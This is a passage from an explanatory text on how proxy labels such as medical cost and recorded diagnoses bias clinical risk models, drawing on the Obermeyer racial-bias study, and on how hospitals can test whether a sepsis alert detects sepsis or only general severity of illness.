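Palliative care may also affect the outcome the models predict. In 2010 Jennifer Temel and colleagues reported a trial of 151 patients with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer. Those who received palliative care from the start lived a median of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 months for the others. If early palliative care helps some patients live past a year, a model trained on deaths within 12 months will count them as people who didn't need it.

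## Spending and recorded diagnoses used as measures of illness

American health systems wanted to find people whose long-term illnesses required closer attention, but like the developers of palliative care models, they had no recorded measure of need. Many used spending as the label instead. Patients with high medical costs are often very ill, but some groups of patients cost less than others who are just as ill. A diagnosis is recorded only if the patient saw a doctor who looked for the illness and wrote it down, though it seems a more direct measure of illness than spending.

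### A care programme that ranked patients by future cost

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

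The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

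Obermeyer and colleagues compared these scores with the health of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, a difference that the researchers associate with a 30% difference in mortality.

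### How a model can be right about cost and wrong about illness

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

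But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was on average $1,801 a year lower. Let *k* be a group's average spending per chronic condition. If the model predicts cost correctly, patients with a predicted cost of *R* have on average:

Number of conditions = *R* / *k*

Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 per condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients. At a predicted cost of $20,000, white patients have four conditions on average and Black patients have five. A more accurate cost model would not remove this difference, because the hospital really does spend less per condition on Black patients. In the actual data, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, which implies that spending per condition was roughly a fifth lower for Black patients.

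Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Because of this higher cost, their average score was slightly higher, and they made up 17.7% of patients scoring above the 97th percentile, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample. Someone who looked only at these shares might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

Insurance doesn't remove every barrier to care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get transport, time off work or child care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors may reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

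### What a fairer ranking would change

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which no model would have in advance. It also added only Black patients from below the threshold, although some white patients there must have been very ill too.

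The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
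|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new label also captured 41% more of the chronic conditions, while the share of avoidable costs hardly changed.

There is a reasonable case for predicting cost, but a hospital that wants to prevent expensive crises should prefer the avoidable-cost label to total cost. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and cost data are complete and easy to obtain. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care.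 The avoidable-cost label captured more avoidable costs than total cost did and also selected more Black patients.

Doctors decided whether to enrol most of the patients the algorithm referred, so they could have corrected its errors. But 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

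After the study, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the method the same, so this is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

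The label based on chronic conditions also has a weakness, because it relies mainly on diagnoses in hospital records. If Black patients were also less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap in illness was larger than 4.8 to 3.8, and the retrained model still ranked some of them too low.

### What a recorded stroke measures

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, examined this weakness in recorded diagnoses by using hospital records to predict strokes. Some of the strongest predictors were ones a doctor would expect, such as a previous stroke or a history of heart disease, but others included accidental injury, sinusitis, an abnormal breast finding and colon cancer screening.

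Some of these predictors could have a real link with stroke. A fall, for example, might be an early symptom. But it is hard to see why an abnormal breast finding would make a stroke more likely. A simpler explanation is that people who see a doctor about sinusitis or attend cancer screening use health care often, so they are more likely to have a mild stroke checked, even if the only symptom is a numb hand or slurred speech for an hour. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may wait for the symptoms to pass, and then the stroke is never recorded.

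A recorded diagnosis is the last step in a chain. The person must have the illness, seek care, get a test that could detect it, and have a doctor or coder enter it in the record. Leaving aside people with a diagnosis they don't really have:

P(recorded) = P(ill) × P(seeks care | ill) × P(tested | ill and seeks care) × P(coded | ill and tested)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who have completed the earlier steps. A model trained on recorded diagnoses predicts the product of all four probabilities, so an input can improve its predictions by helping to predict any one of them. Sinusitis, for example, may be almost useless for predicting the first probability but quite useful for predicting the second.

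Small losses at each step add up. If 97% of people with an illness get through each of the last three steps, records capture 91% of cases. If 84% get through each step, records capture 59%. The billing codes used to train the first Epic Sepsis Model depended on a similar series of steps.

The "moral hazard" in the paper's title is the tendency of people to use more health care when insurance pays for it. A hospital that offered stroke prevention to everyone with a high predicted risk would direct some of that help to people who already see doctors often. Their extra visits would produce more diagnoses, and those diagnoses would become training data for the next version of the model.

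### Two groups with the same amount of illness

In this made-up example, 10% of the people in each of two groups of equal size have an illness. Records capture 90% of the cases in group A and 60% of the cases in group B. The model predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly on average.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the illness | 10% | 10% |
| Cases that reach the records | 90% | 60% |
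| People with a recorded diagnosis | 9% | 6% |
| Average predicted risk | 9% | 6% |

The predictions of 9% for group A and 6% for group B would pass a calibration check because they match the recorded rates exactly. But a hospital that offered treatment at a predicted risk of 8% or higher would offer it to everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

The same distortion affects individual rankings. Suppose everyone within a group has the same recording rate. A person in group B with a real risk of 14% gets a prediction of 8.4%, while a person in group A with a real risk of 9.5% gets 8.55% and ranks higher. At equal predictions, the real risk in group B is one and a half times that in group A.

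Researchers can't detect the error from the records alone, because the records would look the same if they were complete and the illness really were less common in group B. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need other data, such as test results from people who did not ask for a test.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available input can fail when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they expect useful information to improve the model's predictions and training to ignore the rest.

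For the two groups above, telling a model which group each person belongs to makes it better at predicting recorded diagnoses but worse at predicting illness. Without that information, the model would predict 7.5% for everyone, the average of the recorded rates of 9% and 6%. This is wrong about recorded diagnoses in both groups, but it correctly treats the groups as equally ill. Both predictions are 2.5 points below the true rate of 10%, so the average squared error is 6.25. With the information, the model would predict 9% and 6%, which are 1 and 4 points too low, so the average squared error is (1 + 16) / 2, or 8.5.

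Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let *X* be the inputs a model already has and *Z* an extra input. Their formula for the change in average squared error on the true outcome can be written as:

Error with *Z* − error without *Z* = *V* − 2*C*

Among people with the same *X*, *V* is the average variance that *Z* adds to the model's predictions, and *C* is the average covariance of those predictions with the true outcome. *V* can't be negative, so if *C* is zero or negative, any input that changes the predictions makes them worse. In the example, *V* is 2.25, and *C* is zero because illness is equally common in both groups.

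For a model that is linear in *Z*, this means developers should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. By the same formula, an input can make the model worse even if it is weakly associated with illness in the same direction as the proxy. For example, if each extra check-up a year is associated with two more recorded cases per 100 people but fewer than one more real case, the model does better without the number of check-ups as an input.

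The same input can predict more recorded diagnoses but less illness. Suppose two people each have three recorded conditions, but one sees a doctor every month and the other once a year. The monthly visitor is likely to get more diagnoses in the coming year. But doctors found the other person's three conditions in far fewer visits, which suggests that this person may have more undiagnosed illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to crime. Of two people with identical arrest records, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

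They also tested the idea on the data Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 inputs, including current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

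The result has some limits. The released data are synthetic to protect privacy, and their statistical relationships approximate those in the real records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed past spending and demographic details together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Developers seldom know the true outcome, so they usually can't check the rule directly and must rely on assumptions about how the proxy arises.

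The advice to leave inputs out applies only to labels with a systematic error. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra information generally helps. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give an example of the harm from leaving information out. They predicted diabetes using data on 18,000 people from a national survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. A model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for white people. If screening were recommended above a 1.5% risk, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening likely to benefit them.

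Whether a hospital should include race or past spending in a model therefore depends partly on how the training data measure illness. Race improved the predictions of diabetes because the survey tested people for the disease. In a model trained on cost, race could help predict which patients the health system spends less on.

### Choosing a different label

The simplest remedy is to train the model on a target closer to the programme's purpose, as was done for the avoidable-cost and chronic-condition models. This requires no new statistical method, but "need" can mean several things. A patient with one badly controlled condition may gain much more from an extra nurse than a patient with six well-controlled ones. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and choosing patients by their number of conditions relies on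 the same assumption.

Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolment can also raise a patient's costs while improving their health, so a cost model retrained on such patients would count them as needier.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a metric that can be used to compare labels before training a full model. It is based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients at high predicted risk, the difference in AEquity between Black and white patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), but was not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions (−0.04 to 0.16).

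This agrees with the 2019 finding that chronic conditions are the better label. A hospital could use such a check to reject a poor label early, but a label can pass and still be inaccurate. Diagnoses could be equally easy to learn in two groups even if doctors missed far more cases in one. Among patients at lower risk, the metric also differed between races for every label in the study.

Users of a dataset also need to know where its labels came from. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), dataset documentation should explain who chose the labels and how they produced them, and highlight proxies with a high risk of bias. Their example of a proxy is health care cost used to estimate need. Such documentation would warn developers about the problem, but it can't supply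 the missing measure of illness. According to the review *Bias in AI systems* (2026), using billing codes as a proxy for disease burden is a common source of racial bias in clinical risk scores.

### Using several labels

A model can also combine labels, as the manufacturer's index of health and cost did. This works best when the labels are wrong for different reasons, because their errors then partly cancel out. Blood test results, emergency visits and patients' own reports of their health can be combined in this way.

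Averaging several labels does not remove an error they all share. Suppose three diagnoses are each equally common in groups A and B, but records capture 90% of cases in A and 60% in B. The average of the three will make group B look a third less ill than group A. All three labels depend on people seeing a doctor, so adding a fourth of the same kind would not help.

Someone also has to choose the index's weights. Giving more weight to cost will select more high-cost patients, while giving more weight to chronic conditions will select more patients who are ill but cost less. The hospital can use data to see how each choice affects enrolment, but it has to decide what the programme should achieve. Reporting results for each label separately, as in the table of retrained models, at least lets the hospital see what it gives up with each choice.

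### Measuring a sample directly

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people when it would cost too much to collect for everyone. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show whether the proxy is misleading.

Suppose a hospital tests 500 randomly chosen people from each of the two groups in the example. It would expect to find about 50 people with the illness in each group, of whom about 45 in group A and 30 in group B would already have a diagnosis on record. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The hospital could then divide each group's predictions by its recording rate, which would raise both group A's 9% and group B's 6% to 10%.

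The correction would be rough. With only 50 cases, the recording rate in group B could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%, which puts the corrected average between 8% and 13%. Recording rates also vary within groups, so a single correction for group B would be too large for some people and too small for others. The people who agree to a test may be the ones who already see doctors often, so the hospital would have to work hard to include those who don't.

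Direct measurement works well for diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, which last for years and have cheap tests. Strokes are harder to measure this way because few people in a random sample will be having one on the day of the test. No single test would confirm or rule out sepsis.

Doctors' testing decisions offer a partial substitute. Conference slides from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, describe how Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied heart attacks in emergency patients. They used test results for patients whom doctors had tested, and looked for later signs of a missed heart attack in the others. This approach includes patients whom a model trained only on test results would leave out. But a missed heart attack shows up only if the patient later returns to a hospital or dies, so the method may still overlook people who survive and don't return.

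## How to test what a score detects

A hospital can use the tests below to find out whether an alert detects sepsis or severe illness in general. Most require old records from a period when the score was running, ideally with its results hidden from staff. One also requires clinicians' time, and the last requires a developer who can retrain the model.

### Write down the condition and the action

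Before anyone looks at results, the hospital should write down which patients the alert should find, how early, and what staff will do when it fires. A sepsis alert, for example, might be meant to find adult inpatients with sepsis who have not had antibiotics, early enough for a doctor to start them sooner. An alert for a patient already on antibiotics would then not count as a success, even if the patient has sepsis.

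The statement should also say how many false alarms the hospital would accept to find one more case. If that number is *k*, the hospital can compare alerts by their net benefit:

Net benefit = correct alerts − false alerts / *k*

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients.

A vague statement of the score's purpose makes the later tests much less useful. "Patients at risk from sepsis", for example, could cover almost anyone who is very ill. Hospitals may also change the purpose after seeing the results, as Banner Health did when it redirected its sepsis alert towards any acute deterioration. That can be sensible, but the hospital then needs to evaluate the alert again for its new purpose.

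### Test the score against sepsis, death and intensive care

The next step is to calculate the same measures for sepsis, death and transfer to intensive care in the same patients. The hospital needs a record of all three outcomes for every patient, including those the alert never flagged.

In the earlier example, 400 of 10,000 inpatients have sepsis. The hospital's existing alert flags all 680 severely ill patients and nobody else. The hospital now tries a second alert, the infection alert, which also uses signs of infection.

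| Flagged by the infection alert | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 200 | 96 of 480 |
| Not severely ill | 80 of 200 | 91 of 9,120 |

As before, 20% of severely ill patients die and 0.5% of the others, whether or not they have sepsis. The two alerts compare as follows:

| | Severity-only alert | Infection alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 680 | 427 |
| Sensitivity for sepsis | 50% | 60% |
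| PPV for sepsis | 29% | 56% |
| AUROC for sepsis | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity for death | 74% | 29% |
| PPV for death | 20% | 12% |
| AUROC for death | 0.84 | 0.62 |

A hospital that chose between the two alerts by how well they predict death would pick the worse one for sepsis. The infection alert finds 40 more patients with sepsis and raises 187 false alarms instead of 480. If the hospital accepts four false alarms for each extra case, the net benefit is 193 for the infection alert (240 − 187/4) and 80 for the severity-only alert (200 − 480/4). But if the hospital wants a senior nurse to see every severely ill patient, the severity-only alert is clearly better, because the infection alert flags only 256 of those 680 patients.

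Errors in the sepsis label can make this test misleading. Suppose the records miss 30% of real sepsis cases and wrongly show sepsis in 2% of other patients, and that these errors are unrelated to the alerts. The infection alert's AUROC for sepsis would then appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.79, not far above its 0.62 for death. The severity-only alert would drop to 0.63. Comparing two alerts on the same outcome is therefore safer than comparing one alert's results for sepsis and death, because hospitals record deaths much more reliably than sepsis.

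Transfer to intensive care is a less reliable outcome than death. It depends on whether a bed is free, whether the patient wants intensive treatment, and sometimes on the alert, if staff can see it.

### Compare patients who are equally ill

A score that measures only severity can't distinguish severely ill patients with sepsis from equally ill patients without it. To check whether a score can, the hospital repeats the test among severely ill patients only. In the example, the severity-only alert flags all 680 of them, so its AUROC for sepsis falls to 0.50. The infection alert flags 80% of those with sepsis and 20% of those without, so its AUROC is 0.80.

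The comparison group should include patients with internal bleeding, heart failure, pancreatitis or a clot in the lung, since they might also set off a sepsis alert. Comparing patients who have sepsis with patients who have an infection but no organ dysfunction is also useful, because a score that can't separate those groups may be detecting infection rather than sepsis.

The result depends on how the hospital measures severity. If "severely ill" covers a wide range and the patients with sepsis are mostly at the worse end, a score that measures only severity will still seem to detect sepsis. SOFA is an awkward choice for matching patients because it is also part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The test can also be too easy if the comparison patients all have a definite diagnosis of something else, because this leaves out the uncertain cases in which doctors most need help.

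### Measure what the score adds to a plain severity score

Comparing equally ill patients requires dividing them into groups, which wastes information when severity varies continuously. The hospital can instead fit a model that contains both measures:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × severity + *b*₂ × score

Here *p* is the probability of sepsis. If *b*₂ is close to zero, the score adds little to severity in predicting sepsis. In the example, severity alone has an AUROC of 0.73 for sepsis. Adding the infection alert raises it to 0.83, but adding the severity-only alert leaves it at 0.73.

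The plain score should be as good as the hospital can make it. If it measures severity crudely, a new score could improve the prediction just by measuring severity better. The hospital can check for this by testing whether the new score also improves the prediction of death among patients without sepsis. If it does, the new score is probably measuring severity, at least partly.

The plain score should include age too. Tuttle and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model across all ages, counting one result per hospital stay, but 0.75 among patients over 69. Those older patients accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, and sepsis was ten times as common among them as among patients under 34. Part of the overall result therefore probably comes from separating older patients from younger ones.

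Some researchers test whether a model detects more than severity by retraining it without a severity score. *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* describes six models for patients who had surgery for bleeding inside the skull. The researchers retrained all six without the SOFA severity score. The AUROC of their XGBoost model, a set of decision trees, fell in the original test data but changed little in three outside groups of patients. They conclude that SOFA alone doesn't explain the model's accuracy, but acknowledge that other inputs, such as ventilation and level of consciousness, also reflect severity. Removing SOFA is a weak test because a model can partly reconstruct it from such inputs. A more direct test would be to check whether adding the finished model's score to SOFA improves sepsis prediction.

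*Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* measured how much routine admission data improved a model that contained only blood markers, using data on Swedish patients with suspected sepsis. It left out information recorded close to the outcome. The comparison tests added value, but its baseline is blood markers rather than a severity score.

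### Remove predictions made after clinicians acted

To exclude alerts that came after a doctor had acted, the hospital needs the time of every score and of every order that suggests someone suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. It then deletes each patient's scores from the first such order onwards and recalculates the results. When Kamran and colleagues did this with the first Epic Sepsis Model, its AUROC fell to about the level of chance.

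In the example, suppose doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 150 of the 240 sepsis patients whom the infection alert flagged, but for none of the 187 patients with false alarms. Staff would then learn something new from the alert about only 90 patients with sepsis. Among flagged patients without an antibiotic order, 32% would have sepsis, compared with 56% of all flagged patients.

This test can be too harsh if it deletes later scores only for patients with sepsis, as in the Michigan study. One solution is to give each patient without sepsis a cutoff time too, chosen at random from those of patients with sepsis. The test can also be too harsh when an order has nothing to do with suspected sepsis. Surgeons often give antibiotics to prevent an infection, for example, and deleting every later score could remove a useful warning.

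The test can also be too lenient, because a doctor may suspect sepsis well before placing an order. If a nurse phoned the doctor at 9:00, the alert fired at 9:20, and the doctor ordered a culture at 9:40, the alert would appear from the records to have given 20 minutes' warning.

### Count patients and predictions separately

A score that updates every 15 minutes produces hundreds of predictions during a long stay. A patient-level evaluation reduces these to one result per stay, usually the highest score. A prediction-level evaluation looks at scores throughout the stay and checks whether sepsis followed each one within a set time. Using both methods, Tuttle and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction for the same Epic model.

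Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after arrival, and the alert fires at 2, 10 and 28 hours. If alerts count as correct only in the eight hours before sepsis, the patient-level result is one success, and the first two alerts are not counted. At the prediction level, one alert was right and two were wrong, which is closer to what the doctor who answered them experienced.

In their patient-level analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis. They argue that the AUROC matches no real clinical decision, because it compares an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis to an entire stay for those without it. Sensitivity and specificity can still be interpreted separately. The alert fired in the eight hours before sepsis in 62% of cases, with a median warning of two hours.

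The length of each stay matters because every new score is another chance of a false alarm. If each hourly score has a probability *q* of crossing the threshold, and the scores are independent, then over *n* hours:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 2%, the probability is 10% over five hours and 62% over 48 hours. Real scores change slowly, so the probability would rise less steeply. But 2% is realistic, since Tuttle and colleagues found that 1.7% to 2.9% of predictions crossed the threshold after the first two hours. Short stays among patients without sepsis therefore made the study's patient-level result look better.

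The bias went the other way among intensive care patients in Berlin. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a model trained on American data to 40,132 admissions. They first used each patient's highest score, counting scores before sepsis began for patients with sepsis and scores before discharge (or within seven days) for the others. They then shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the times at which the other patients developed it. This raised the patient-level AUROC by 0.08, because patients without sepsis no longer had extra time to reach a high score. A patient-level evaluation can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on which group has the longer records.

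Do and colleagues also tested a single prediction made six hours before sepsis began. In Berlin, this gave an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.67 when they used every hourly prediction. In the American data, matching the prediction times of patients with and without sepsis reduced the single-prediction AUROC by 0.14. Before matching, the model scored patients without sepsis near the end of their stay, when most were stable and easy to recognise as low risk. Researchers can't use the six-hour test on a live ward, because nobody knows when sepsis is six hours away.

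Prediction-level results also depend on choices such as the prediction window: testing whether a score predicts sepsis within four hours gives a different result from testing it over 12 hours. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* that a single pooled accuracy figure is hard to interpret when studies use different prediction windows and many reuse the same public datasets.

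A hospital should report both kinds of result and the number of alarms staff would receive. In Berlin, a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis would have produced 0.14 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, even with repeats silenced for four hours. That is more than three alarms a day per patient, or about 67 a day in a 20-bed unit where nobody has sepsis.

### Have clinicians review flagged and unflagged patients

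Chart review can replace an automatic label with a clinician's judgement. The hospital draws random samples of flagged and unflagged patients and asks clinicians, who can't see the scores or alerts, to judge which patients had sepsis and when it began. Banner's bedside study of 40 flagged patients could estimate PPV but not sensitivity, because nobody reviewed unflagged patients.

Reviewing equal numbers from each group creates a problem, since unflagged patients are far more common. Suppose clinicians review 200 patients from each group for the infection alert:

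| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 427 | 9,573 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Sepsis found | 112 | 3 |
| Patients represented by each review | 2.1 | 48 |
| Estimated sepsis cases | 239 | 144 |

Without a correction, sensitivity would appear to be 112 out of 115, or 97%. To correct it, let *N* be the number of patients in each group and *r* the share of reviewed patients who had sepsis:

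Sensitivity = *N*(flagged) *r*(flagged) / [*N*(flagged) *r*(flagged) + *N*(unflagged) *r*(unflagged)]

This gives a sensitivity of 239 / (239 + 144), or 62%, close to the true 60%. But the estimate is based on only three cases among the unflagged patients reviewed. Allowing for chance, the true share of unflagged patients with the condition could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%, so sensitivity could be from 37% to 89%. Reviewing 1,000 unflagged patients would narrow that range to about 48% to 72%.

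The hospital can save effort by reviewing a larger share of the unflagged patients who had a culture, received antibiotics or were severely ill, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still include patients for whom nobody ordered a culture or antibiotics, because that group includes patients whose sepsis staff never noticed.

Published accuracy figures don't always describe the whole hospital population. epocrates' *Sepsis tied to nearly 1 in 5 pediatric hospital deaths nationwide* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 69.9% and a specificity of 93.1% for the Pediatric Sepsis Event, a definition for counting cases of sepsis in children's hospital records. If that specificity applied to all admissions, the definition would wrongly include 6.9% of children without sepsis, but only 1.3% of 3.9 million admissions met it. The accuracy figures must therefore come from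 a group in which sepsis was harder to rule out, and specificity across all admissions must be nearly 99%. Sensitivity across all admissions could also differ from the published figure.

Clinician review can also show whether a simpler, automatic method is good enough. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a simple automatic selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully reviewed set. The overall results were similar, but errors in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially. Narrower selection rules improved the match, though the researchers warn that a much narrower group could have its own biases.

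### When the reviewers disagree

Experienced doctors often disagree about who has sepsis. In 2016 Chanu Rhee and colleagues asked 94 physicians, most of them intensive care specialists, to classify five written cases of patients with infection and organ dysfunction. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.29. Kappa compares observed agreement, *A*, with the agreement expected by chance, *E*:

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

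A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Most of the physicians said they were confident in applying the definitions, so confidence is a poor guide to agreement.

At least two clinicians should review each chart independently, and a third can decide the cases they disagree on. The hospital should report how often the first two agreed. It can also calculate positive predictive value (PPV) with and without the disputed cases. Suppose the first two reviewers both found sepsis in 80 of the 200 flagged patients, and the third found it in 32 more whom they had disagreed on. PPV would be 40% without those 32 patients and 56% with them. A hospital choosing between alerts can be more confident in its choice if the same alert performs better under both counts.

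Small errors matter most among unflagged patients. If reviewers wrongly diagnosed sepsis in 2% of the 9,413 unflagged patients who didn't have it, the infection alert would appear to miss another 188 cases, and its estimated sensitivity would fall from 60% to 41%.

Two reviewers can agree on a diagnosis and both be wrong. If the treating doctor wrote "sepsis" on the first page of the chart, both may accept it, and they may judge a case differently if they know that the patient died. The hospital can reduce these influences by having them read the chart in two stages. They first see only what was available when the alert fired, or at a random time for unflagged patients, and say whether they would have suspected sepsis. They then read the rest and make a final diagnosis. The first answer shows whether a doctor could have suspected sepsis at the time, and the final diagnosis is the better reference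 standard.

### Take out inputs that record clinicians' behaviour

A developer can test how much a model relies on clinicians' decisions by retraining it without orders, prescriptions and other such decisions, then comparing the two versions. The accuracy of a model trained only on those decisions shows how well they predict the outcome without any measurements from the patient.

The timing of a laboratory test can predict a patient's survival better than the test's result. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For each kind, it compared how well the result and the timing predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after the study period. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous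 test of the same kind.

The study's white blood cell results show why the timing of a test matters. Of the patients whose count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at 4 pm and 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient or the patient is already in hospital. Differences in where patients had the test explained only part of the pattern.

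Merely having a test on record was associated with whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests common at routine check-ups, they were less likely to die.

A test's timing predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests (68%) where either one improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Those 118 were 56% of all 210 tests with enough repeat measurements. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their study doesn't show that timing would matter more than results in a full clinical model. Some test results also vary naturally over the day. The study measured long-term survival rather than sepsis, but a sepsis model that uses the same kind of records can also learn from clinicians'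 test-ordering habits.

Billing records provide a more extreme case. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals. Their models used basic patient and admission details and a list of what the hospital had charged for on the first day, such as scans, drugs and blood tests. They had no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers compared them with published models that used full medical records:

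| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges alone came fairly close to the full-record models. The comparison is not exact, because the full-record models came from two hospitals and had 24 hours of data, while the charges covered only the first calendar day, which could be half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. A charge can also reflect the patient's condition quite directly. A ventilator charge, for example, shows that the patient can't breathe unaided, so the AUROC of 0.89 doesn't measure doctors' suspicion alone.

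Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat this kind of benchmark before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how a model that responds to test orders could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, and the result is normal. The doctor may rule out the condition, but the model will still show a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the risk is high.

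Removing the list of orders isn't always enough, because a lactate result also reveals that someone ordered the test. Developers often add an input that marks each missing measurement, as Do and colleagues did, or fill the gaps with estimates. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing laboratory results but still lets some information about testing patterns reach the final prediction. The researchers measured the contribution of this information in separate analyses. A stricter test would use only measurements that every patient gets on a fixed schedule. Nurses check sicker patients' vital signs more often, so the extra readings would have to be removed to give every patient the same frequency.

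Studying only patients with a minimum number of laboratory results doesn't help, because it would select sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Compared with healthy patients, those with a severe illness that constantly threatened their lives had laboratory results on about five times as many days, and medication orders on almost seven times as many.

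A drop in accuracy after removing these inputs doesn't always mean they were harmful. The warning score based on nurses' records, for example, may have helped because doctors didn't know that a nurse was worried. The hospital has to check whether the person who receives the alert already has the information. Removing inputs also can't fix a label that includes only the cases doctors recognised.

### Attempts to improve sepsis labels

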